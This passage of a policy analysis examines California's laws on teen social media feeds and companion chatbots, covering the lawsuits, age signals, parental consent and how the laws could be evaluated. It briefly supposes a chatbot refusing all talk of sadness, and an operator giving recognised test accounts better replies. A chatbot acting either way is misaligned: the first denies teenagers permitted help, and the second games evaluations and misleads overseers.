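Meta (2025) relied on *Moody* when it sued over SB 976, arguing that its "expressive choices" affect every feed it offers. Courthouse News' *Social media companies call California law restricting personalized feeds for minors unconstitutional* reported that other platforms compared themselves to newspapers, since the state can't tell a newspaper what to print or how. The attorney general's office replied that the law "is about protecting speech", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social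 Media Access Law* (2025).

By then the Ninth Circuit had rejected a broader challenge, in which NetChoice asked it to block the feed rule for every platform the rule covers. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Nelson (2025) wrote for a three-judge panel that NetChoice had not shown that the rule's unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. The judges placed feeds on a spectrum from those that express a platform's own message to those that mostly reflect what users have shown they want.

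In the same ruling, the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 976's requirement that platforms hide "likes" from minors by default, mainly because it applied a stricter standard than the district court had. The district court had found that the provision did not depend on content and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny, according to Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. The Ninth Circuit decided that it did depend on content and applied strict scrutiny. According to EPIC, the judges reasoned that the state could instead have encouraged websites to offer voluntary filters.

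In an August 2026 order, Judge Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined how particular feeds work. Each company's system first filters out posts that break the company's rules, then ranks the rest. Meta's system estimates how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and combines the estimates into one score.

Davila accepted that the filtering is expressive, because a company that removes hate speech takes a view on it, but he decided that the ranking is not. He wrote that a platform that shows someone cat videos has no opinion about cats, and he called the resulting feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

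The companies replied that people design these systems and choose their goals. YouTube, for instance, said it aims for users' long-term satisfaction. Davila answered that choosing a goal is different from choosing what to convey. An appeals court could disagree. A newspaper editor who prints whatever readers will find most satisfying is still editing, and a company could argue that it uses its algorithm to do the same for each user individually.

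The companies also argued that the rule interferes with teenagers' right to receive information. Davila noted that SB 976 removes nothing from the platforms and that minors can still search. That is a fair answer for teenagers who know what they want, but it is less satisfying on YouTube, which hosts 20 billion videos, because teenagers can't search for hobbies they have never heard of.

EPIC (2026), whose brief Davila cited several times, thinks companies are losing because they must now explain exactly what is expressive about their feeds. But the order is preliminary. Davila wrote that further facts could still show that the provisions are unconstitutional, and the companies have appealed.

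His reasoning also creates a problem for California. The state does best in court when it argues that its law doesn't depend on what the feed contains, yet some of the more persuasive evidence of harm concerns content, such as posts about self-harm that an algorithm keeps recommending. The state's 2022 design code ran into this problem. According to EPIC's letter, a single mention of "harmful content" in the code's risk assessment section led the Ninth Circuit to find that the whole section probably violated the First Amendment.

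SB 1119's conversation rules could face a similar objection, because they depend on what the chatbot says. Courts have barely begun to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, Anne Conway, the federal judge in the Sewell Setzer case, wrote that she was not prepared to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that stage. The parties then settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

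### The suits against AB 1709

Google, Meta and TikTok sued over AB 1709 on 4 November 2026, the day after Shekhovtsova's commentary appeared. They had filed separate suits over SB 976 a year earlier. The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026) lists three federal complaints against Attorney General Rob Bonta. Google and its subsidiary YouTube filed in San Jose, Meta in San Francisco and TikTok in Los Angeles.

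Each company wants a court to declare the challenged provisions unlawful for its own services and stop the state from enforcing them. A win would not automatically benefit other platforms.

Meta, TikTok and Google all say that AB 1709 violates the First Amendment. Meta says in its complaint that the law would make the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech" (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). TikTok says it would have to redesign its service for younger users. Judging by The Dispute Index's summary, Google challenges the limit on personalised feeds on free speech grounds and the autoplay ban under a federal statute.

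That statute is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. All three companies argue that it overrides AB 1709. California can answer that it is regulating the companies' design rather than what users post. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar distinction in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast the user was travelling. Evidence about children's wellbeing hardly matters to the Section 230 claim, because if the claim succeeds, the state can't enforce the rules against these companies however well the rules work.

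The state has not yet given a detailed public answer. On 5 November Bonta's office said it was reviewing the complaints and was committed to defending laws that protect children online, according to Associated Press' *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children* (2026). On 7 December the companies were still hoping the courts would act before the law takes effect in January, according to KQED.

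Davila's order helps California because SB 976 and AB 1709 both restrict personalised feeds. But a judge in Los Angeles doesn't have to follow it, and the Ninth Circuit could overturn it. AB 1709 is also harder to defend if a court decides that feeds are speech, because a judge could see SB 976, which lets a parent restore the feed, as a less restrictive way to pursue the same aim.

How courts rule on AB 1709 may depend largely on whether judges think it bans features or teenagers' use of social media. EPIC reported in June that every trial court to rule on the merits of a social media ban had suspended it, although appeals courts had let two such laws take effect while the cases continued. Legislators then adopted the kind of feature rule that EPIC had recommended. But the bill's findings still justify a minimum age, and EPIC had warned that this kind of framing would lead to worse rulings.

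Florida offers some support for the Electronic Frontier Foundation's fear that AB 1709 will work as a full ban. EPIC says companies there have complied with a similar law by deleting or suspending children's accounts and have kept their addictive features. But Florida's law restricts accounts, so companies there may have had less to gain from building a version without those features than they would in California. Meta says AB 1709 would force it either to remove features or to cut off thousands of Californian teenagers, but it has not said which it would choose.

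### How a service learns a user's age

Every rule for minors also affects adults if a company must check users' ages to apply it. California has tried to limit the intrusion by relying first on the age signal that AB 1043 requires phones to provide. A parent can enter a child's age, and an app receives only the age bracket, not the date of birth. The app's developer treats the bracket as correct unless it has its own clear and convincing information that the user is a different age. If no signal arrives, a platform or chatbot operator that needs the user's age must use the methods in the attorney general's regulations under SB 976.

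One signal can then trigger several laws.

| Signal | Social media | Companion chatbots from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13, or 13 to 15 | No personalised feed or autoplay | Child protections, and parents can block access |
| 16 to 17 | Personalised feed only with a parent's consent | Child protections, with looser rules on memory |
| Adult | No restriction under these laws | No child protections |
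| None | No personalised feed or autoplay until the platform establishes the user's age | The operator establishes the user's age or applies the child protections to everyone |

The age signal reveals very little. An app learns less from a family entering "14" on a phone than it might from the child's first post. The serious privacy questions arise when the signal is missing, and the attorney general is still settling them. In May 2026, he invited comments on proposed rules for determining age and obtaining parental consent, according to Law360's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a case page with later updates.

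A self-declared age reveals almost nothing about the user but is easy to falsify, as ITIF points out in its report on chatbots. An ID check is more accurate, but it reveals the user's name and excludes adults without government ID.

Age estimation falls in between. OpenAI estimates ChatGPT users' ages from signals such as how long an account has existed and the times of day someone is active. If the system mistakes an adult for a child, the adult must take a selfie for a face scan. Many users would never have to show an ID, but the company studies everyone's behaviour.

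The Electronic Frontier Foundation has long opposed mandatory age checks, arguing that they make adults as well as children hand over information before they can read or speak online, which threatens anonymity and creates records that thieves can steal. In October 2025, for example, the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled customer support, including appeals over age. SB 976 generally requires platforms to delete information collected for age checks immediately, which would reduce the risk of theft if every contractor complied.

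Supporters of California's approach can reply that a device signal avoids most ID checks. A parent who declares a child's age once doesn't have to repeat it to every app or upload a passport. This is a good answer as long as the signal is available and companies are allowed to rely on it.

The age signal may often be missing at first, because AB 1709 begins six months before companies must add the age question to phones already in use. Until then, a platform may receive no signal from a phone bought in 2025. If so, it must use another method or withhold the feed. The law could therefore be most intrusive when it begins, unless Apple and Google add the question early.

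The signal also protects privacy partly by not verifying the stated age. California could require documents or face scans to catch more children who give a false age, but that would make the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection much stronger. None of the methods described here is both hard to fool and almost free of personal data.

ITIF proposes that only children's devices should send a signal. A parent would switch on a "child flag", and apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for it. Adults would declare nothing, which would protect their privacy better than AB 1043 does. But apps would treat every device without a flag as an adult's, so children with the least attentive parents would get the least protection. AB 1043 requires everyone to enter the user's age during setup, so it should reach some families that would never look for a flag in the settings.

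The courts have not yet decided whether California's age checks are lawful. When NetChoice challenged the checks in SB 976, the district court found the claim premature because the attorney general had not written the rules for them. Companies will have a specific method to challenge once he writes those rules.

### Who decides for a 15-year-old?

AB 1709 overrides the choice SB 976 gave the parents of a 15-year-old, even if they have watched her use her feed to learn the guitar and think it is good for her.

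The companies also make this objection. The Associated Press quotes TikTok as saying AB 1709 "takes away parents’ rights to determine what’s appropriate for their kids", and Google says parents are in the best position to decide for their families. Yet both companies, along with Meta, had sued to block SB 976's consent rule, which left this decision to parents.

Their two positions are compatible if they want feeds to be on by default, with parents able to turn them off. SB 976 instead keeps feeds off until a parent turns them on. The default matters because many people never change it, and a company that earns money from the feed benefits when it stays on.

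*Brown* partly supports the companies here too. California had defended its games law as a way of supporting parents, who could still buy the games for their children. The Supreme Court replied that some parents didn't mind the games, so the law served "what the State thinks parents ought to want". AB 1709 goes further because parents who disagree have no way round it. But this argument, like the others based on the First Amendment, is much weaker if a feed isn't speech.

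Defenders of a fixed rule can reply that consent leaves each parent to manage alone. A mother may not know what a personalised feed does, and her son may ask every day until she agrees. If his friends' parents have all consented and she refuses, he also misses the videos they talk about. A rule for everyone under 16 spares her that argument, and his friends lose the feed as well.

This reply is only partly convincing against SB 976. Under that law, a parent who does nothing has in effect refused consent, so the child of a busy or uninterested parent is still protected. The reply is more convincing against the parental controls that companies offer voluntarily, which protect a child only if a parent finds them and switches them on.

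Requiring parental consent can also reduce privacy, because a platform must verify that the consenting adult is the child's parent and may have to collect information about both of them. YouTube argued that the phrase "verified parent" was too vague to follow. Davila found its ordinary meaning clear enough, but the attorney general still has to specify what counts as proof. AB 1709 doesn't require this step for under-16s because it gives their parents no say.

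Some teenagers can't rely on a parent to make the choice for them. In its letter, EPIC mentions LGBTQ teenagers who look online for acceptance they can't find nearby. Under SB 976, a 17-year-old with a hostile or absent parent may be unable to get a personalised feed, although she can still search and follow accounts. Neither SB 976 nor AB 1709 lets a mature teenager decide for herself.

SB 1119 leaves more decisions to parents, who can change its time limits and memory settings. ITIF recommends something similar. It opposes time limits fixed by law but wants parents to be able to set them, because a feature that harms one child may help another.

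### Costs and conflicting state rules

Trade associations complain that the chatbot law, SB 1119, is expensive to follow. The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that its duties were overly prescriptive and burdensome, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June version. The enacted law meets part of the objection with less frequent audits and a temporary exemption for smaller companies, but a start-up must still assess risks, build parental controls and prepare for lawsuits.

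ITIF worries more about vague duties than about paperwork. It argues that companies required to prevent loosely defined "harm" risk expensive lawsuits if they misjudge what counts, so they may remove useful material about depression, eating disorders or sexuality. SB 1119 reduces this risk by limiting private lawsuits to serious harm. But a cautious operator could still make its chatbot refuse any conversation about sadness, and a teenager with no one else to talk to would be worse off.

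ITIF also thinks many bills cover too much. A chatbot that plays a girlfriend raises different problems from one that summarises a history chapter, and ITIF praises a revised federal bill, the CHAT Act 2.0, for dividing chatbots into tiers. California uses a single broad definition that covers companion chatbots and any general-purpose assistant that can meet a user's social needs. The research gives the state some reason to do so, since children who confide in a chatbot are more likely to use ChatGPT than a dedicated companion.

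The number of states writing rules adds to the cost. ITIF counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026, as well as several in Congress. But Oregon, Georgia, New York and several other states have taken an approach to suicidal users similar to California's, so a company could build one crisis protocol and adjust it. If one state requires a reminder every hour and another every three hours, the company can comply with both by sending it every hour everywhere.

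Other differences are harder to resolve by following the strictest rule. Utah, Texas and Louisiana require a parent's permission for app downloads, while California relies on a declared age and, for 16- and 17-year-olds' feeds, a parent's consent. A company that applied the strictest rules everywhere would restrict families whose own state had left the choice to them. If it instead followed each state's rules, it would have to find out where every user lives, and so collect more personal information.

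## How could anyone find out whether the laws work?

To find out whether California's laws protect children, researchers would have to compare what happened under the laws with what would have happened without them. The reports that SB 243 requires from chatbot operators don't allow that comparison, and teenage suicides are so rare that researchers could detect only a very large effect on them. Studies of more common outcomes could detect smaller effects, but some of them need information that California has not asked companies to provide.

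### What a count of referrals leaves out

From July 2027, operators must report how many times they referred users to a crisis service. Suppose an operator reports 10,000 referrals for one year and 20,000 for the next. The table gives four possible explanations. All the figures are invented.

| What happened | First year | Second year | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot became more popular | 1 million users | 2 million users | No change in referrals per user |
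| Detection improved | 10,000 referrals in 40,000 risky conversations | 20,000 in 40,000 | The safeguard works better |
| More users became suicidal | 10,000 referrals in 20,000 risky conversations | 20,000 in 40,000 | There is more danger, and the safeguard is no better |
| The operator changed its counting | One referral counted per conversation | Every repeat counted too | Possibly nothing |

Knowing the number of users would help identify the first explanation, and a fixed counting rule would exclude the last. To tell the other two apart, someone would have to read a sample of conversations and estimate how many warning signs the chatbot missed. A fall in referrals would be just as ambiguous, because an operator could cause one by making its detection worse.

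Operators don't have to count suicidal ideation in the same way, either. The law requires "evidence-based methods" but defines neither that phrase nor "suicidal ideation", as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. One company might count "I wish I could disappear" while another counts only explicit statements. There is also no baseline from before the law.

According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier draft of SB 243 would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot brought up the subject itself. Comparing detections with referrals would have shown whether operators acted on the warning signs they noticed. A high count of chatbots raising the subject could reflect either danger or good care, because a good chatbot may ask a distressed teenager about suicide.

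### Why suicide figures can't settle the question

The deaths of Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine did much to bring about these laws, but a rough calculation shows why counting teenage suicides probably wouldn't reveal whether the laws work.

The official figures closest to ages 13 to 17 use wider age bands. The California Department of Public Health's *Suicide and Self-Harm Emergency Department (ED) Visit Trends in California, 2021* lists 166 suicides at ages 10 to 18 that year, and the department counted 172 in 2020. Its *Youth and Young Adult Suicide and Self-Harm Emergency Department Visits in California* puts 45 of the 2021 deaths at ages 10 to 14, which leaves 121 at ages 15 to 18. Suicides at age 18 are probably similar in number to those at ages 13 and 14, so the estimate for ages 13 to 17 is about 120 a year.

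This number would vary even if nothing in teenagers' lives changed. For rare, independent events, the typical chance variation is about the square root of the average. Here that variation is about 11, so the count would fall between 98 and 142 in about 19 years out of 20.

Suppose deaths fall from 120 in the year before a law to 95 in the year after. Even if the law had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in 11. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. A comparison of one year on each side meets that standard only if the law prevents about 40 deaths a year or more, a third of the total. If the true average is 100 or 140 deaths instead of 120, the required reduction is still between 31% and 36%.

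Smaller effects take longer to detect.

| Fall in suicides | Deaths prevented each year | Years of data needed before and after the law |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 40 | 1 |
| 20% | 24 | 3 |
| 10% | 12 | 12 |
| 2.5% | 3 | About 200 |

The last row may be the most realistic. If chatbots contributed to 5% of these deaths and a law prevented half of those, it would save three lives a year. Nobody knows the real share. Those lives would be well worth saving, but the reduction would never show up in the state's totals, so an unchanged total would not prove that the law had failed.

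The table is also optimistic because it allows only for chance. *Changes in self-harm and suicide in California from 2017–2021* (Lund, Tomsich and colleagues, 2023) reports that the count at ages 10 to 19 was 21 higher in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, than the average for the previous three years. Rates can also fall without a chatbot law. *Understanding and Preventing Suicide Deaths in California* (Bradley and Cox, 2024) reports that the rate at ages 10 to 18 fell about 6%, from 3.5 per 100,000 in 2021 to 3.3 in 2022. If SB 243 had begun in January 2022, its supporters could have credited it with that fall.

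The figures are also slow to arrive. It can take several months to confirm a death as suicide and a full year to finalise the data, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Data on Suicide and Self Harm*. In August 2026 the department's dashboard, *Youth Suicide and Homicide Deaths*, still had no data after 2024. Final figures for 2026, SB 243's first year, may therefore not appear until the end of 2027 or later.

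California could learn more by investigating individual deaths. A state system already combines death certificates with coroners' and police reports, although only 31 of the 58 counties took part in 2021. Bradley and Cox describe a pilot that trains death investigators to record sexual orientation and gender identity, which death certificates generally omit. The state could similarly have investigators record chatbot conversations. This would show how often chatbots were involved, but not whether the people who died would have lived without them.

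### Commoner outcomes

Self-harm leads to far more hospital visits than deaths. The California Department of Public Health counted 13,840 emergency visits for self-harm at ages 10 to 18 in 2021. By the same arithmetic, a researcher could detect a fall of a little over 3% in these visits from one year to the next. Detecting a 2.5% fall would take about two years of data before the laws take effect and two years after, compared with two centuries for deaths.

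Older figures show the difference in precision. The California State Auditor's *Youth Suicide Prevention* (2020) reports that suicides at ages 12 to 19 rose from 163 in 2009 to 188 in 2018. That is a 15% increase, but counts this small would differ that much by chance nearly one time in five. Over the same period, self-harm incidents that led to hospital care rose from 10,861 to 16,314, far more than chance could explain. But part of that rise may be due to the new diagnosis codes that American hospitals adopted in 2015.

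Hospital visits are an imperfect measure of these laws' effects. Some teenagers visit repeatedly, so the totals vary more than the square-root rule implies. Lund and colleagues found that self-harm visits to University of California hospitals by patients aged 10 to 19 rose from an average of 553 a year before the pandemic to 663 in 2020 and 792 in 2021. Changes that large could easily obscure a chatbot law's effect. A successful crisis protocol might also increase visits, if it led teenagers to get treatment for injuries they would otherwise have hidden.

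Researchers can also count emergency visits and hospital stays for suicidal thoughts or attempts. *Trends and Seasonality of Emergency Department Visits and Hospitalizations for Suicidality* reports a yearly rate of 635 per 100,000 children and adolescents in California from 2016 to 2021, with a margin of error of about 3%.

Surveys reach teenagers who never go to hospital, but the wording of the question matters. Almost a quarter of Californians aged 15 to 17 have had thoughts of suicide at some point in their lives, according to the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2024). That figure would change slowly under any law, because a 17-year-old who had such thoughts at 13 will still answer yes. A question about the past year would show a change sooner.

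A fall in suicidal thoughts among teenagers after SB 243 took effect would not be enough to show that the law worked. LAist reports that the share of Hispanic high school students in California who seriously considered suicide dropped from 22% in 2021 to 18% in 2023, before the state had any companion chatbot law. If that decline continued into 2026, a simple before-and-after comparison would make SB 243 look responsible for it.

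A survey could instead ask about something the laws aim to change directly, such as whether a chatbot had encouraged the teenager to self-harm. About 15% of adolescents said yes in one American survey. If researchers questioned 3,000 randomly chosen Californian teenagers before a law and another 3,000 after it, they could detect a fall from 15% to about 12.5%. The answers would still depend on how teenagers understood the question.

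### Comparing states with and without a law

A before-and-after comparison treats everything that changed as an effect of the law. Comparing states at a single moment can also mislead, because they differed to begin with. America's Health Rankings puts the suicide rate at ages 15 to 19 in 2022–2024 at 4.6 per 100,000 in Massachusetts and 29.7 in Alaska, a gap that chatbot laws don't explain.

A method called difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. The researcher measures the change in a state with a law and subtracts the change in a state without one. The example below uses invented figures for self-harm visits per 100,000 teenagers.

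| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with a law | 300 | 270 | −30 |
| State without a law | 400 | 380 | −20 |
| Estimated effect of the law | | | −10 |

The second state can start at a higher level, as long as both states would have seen the same change without the law. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether outcomes in the two states moved in parallel in earlier years. If they did not, there is little reason to trust the estimate.

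By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws. Those in California, New York and Hawaii were already in effect, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, were due to start in 2027.

For SB 243, 2026 is the most useful year because California's rules applied throughout it, while 47 states had no companion chatbot law in force. But Tobey and colleagues list Nevada, Utah, Illinois, Delaware, Maine, Tennessee and Vermont as having laws on chatbots that offer mental health care or claim to, which makes those states weaker comparisons. A careful study would check its results without them.

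From 2027, differences between the laws could also be informative. All twelve require crisis protocols, but only Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require operators to do more for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Connecticut's law is much like AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed. It bans companion chatbots for minors if the chatbots are foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. Connecticut could therefore provide some evidence about the stricter approach California rejected.

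With so few states of each kind, though, an unrelated event in one of them could distort the result. Deaths would be especially hard to use. The Children's Safety Network's *Suicide Death Rates Among Adolescents Aged 10-19, 2021-2024* (2026) does not give rates for some states because their counts are too small, even with four years combined.

The ban on personalised feeds in the social media law, AB 1709, ends at 16, so researchers could also compare Californians just under and just over that age, as Barnes and colleagues did in Australia. But Californians can also get a driving licence at 16, which changes how they spend their time. Making the same comparison in states where 16-year-olds can drive but no feed law applies would help to separate the effect of the law from the effect of driving. The method would work better for time spent on feeds, which could change soon after a birthday,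 than for depression, which may develop over years.

### What would spoil the comparison

Comparing states works only if companies treat teenagers differently from state to state, and often they may not. Reason Foundation's *Examining California's new tech-related laws* argues that California's market is so large that companies often comply with its laws nationwide by default. Chambers and Partners' *California's New Social Media and AI Laws* likewise predicts that changes such as chatbot disclosures will spread across the country.

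Comparisons with other states become less informative as California's influence over companies grows, because a company may respond to California's law by improving its chatbot everywhere. In the invented example, visits might then fall by 30 in both states, and the method would estimate an effect of zero even though the law had caused the whole improvement.

Researchers would then have no unaffected states for comparison and would have to rely on national trends. *Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors Among High School Students* reports 1,952 suicides at ages 14 to 18 across the United States in 2021. Even with a count that large, a fall from one year to the next would have to be at least about 9% to be reliably distinguished from chance, and it could have many causes.

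Laws that start at the same time are also hard to evaluate. Nine states' chatbot laws begin in 2027, leaving fewer states without one to compare with California just as data on SB 243 become available. In California, AB 1709, the warning labels and the age signals all start on 1 January 2027, so if teenagers sleep better that spring, nobody will be able to tell which law caused it.

SB 1119 makes the laws' effects harder to separate, because most of its duties begin on the day the first SB 243 reports are due. Waiting, as Shekhovtsova preferred, would have avoided that overlap. A one-year delay to SB 1119 would have given California a second full year under SB 243, but that year would have been less useful than the first because nine more states' laws would have been taking effect. Companies could still have changed their products nationwide, and the reports would still have contained no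 outcome data.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Companies can run better experiments than states because they can randomly assign features to users. SB 1119 leaves room for such an experiment because it requires usage reminders but sets no interval. An operator could send them every hour to some teenagers and every two hours to others, then compare how long each group kept chatting. Nobody would have to go without a reminder or a crisis referral. The trial would need ethical review and parents' consent, and someone outside the company should also see the results.

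Researchers and a company have shared that work before, when Guess and colleagues ran their 2020 trial of chronological feeds with Meta's help. Meta agreed to take part, but a company that expects embarrassing results can refuse. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers approved by a regulator demand data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to study risks such as harm to minors. Many companion apps fall below that threshold. California legislators considered a process for researchers in SB 1119 but left it out.

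Any such access would have to protect teenagers' privacy. For many questions, totals by age group would be enough. A researcher studying whether referrals work may need to read conversations about suicide, but doesn't need names. Analysing the records on a secure system, without copying them, would reduce the risk of a leak.

Researchers could use test accounts without the companies' help. They could pose as a 14-year-old, send every major chatbot the same messages each year and record how often it responds safely. The SAFE-Teen test has already shown that this is possible with the underlying models, and annual tests of the finished apps would show whether their replies improved after SB 1119. Researchers could also open accounts in both California and a state without a chatbot law. If the chatbot behaved the same way in both, comparing those states would probably reveal little about the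 law's effect.

Governments have long tested shops in a similar way. Under the federal Synar Amendment, states make unannounced inspections of randomly chosen tobacco sellers, usually by sending in an underage buyer. California could test chatbots this way, or protect outside researchers who do, since companies' terms of use commonly forbid false accounts. An operator that recognised the test accounts could give them better replies, so testers would have to vary their messages and keep some of them secret.

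Auditors can examine company records that outsiders can't. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an early draft of SB 243 required independent audits, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. SB 1119 brings audits back, but the public gets only a general summary. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo an audit every year and publish the report, apart from confidential details. But auditors mainly check whether a company follows the rules, so a company could pass every audit even if its time limits did nothing for children's sleep.

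### Laws that expire

An expiry clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. The law's supporters then have to argue for it again, which partly addresses Shekhovtsova's complaint without delaying protection. Of California's main 2026 laws, only the toy ban has an expiry clause.

An expiry date alone doesn't show whether a law works. In 1994, Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years and ordered a study of the ban's effects. The criminologist Christopher Koper, who led a later evaluation, concluded in 2004 that the effects on gun violence were probably small and perhaps too small to measure reliably. The ban lapsed that year. A chatbot law's effect on suicide totals would probably also be hard to measure.

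Legislators could avoid some of that by choosing measurable outcomes before a law starts. For SB 1119, these might include the share of test conversations in which a chatbot responds safely when a user hints at suicide, and the share of teenagers who follow up on a crisis referral. For AB 1709, they might include time spent on feeds and hours of sleep. California has until 1 January 2027 to survey children before AB 1709 begins, as Australia's regulator did before its account ban, but the law doesn't require a survey.

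An expiry clause would also give companies a reason to withhold data and wait for the law to lapse. Legislators could remove that incentive by automatically extending the law for any company that failed to supply the data needed to judge whether it works.
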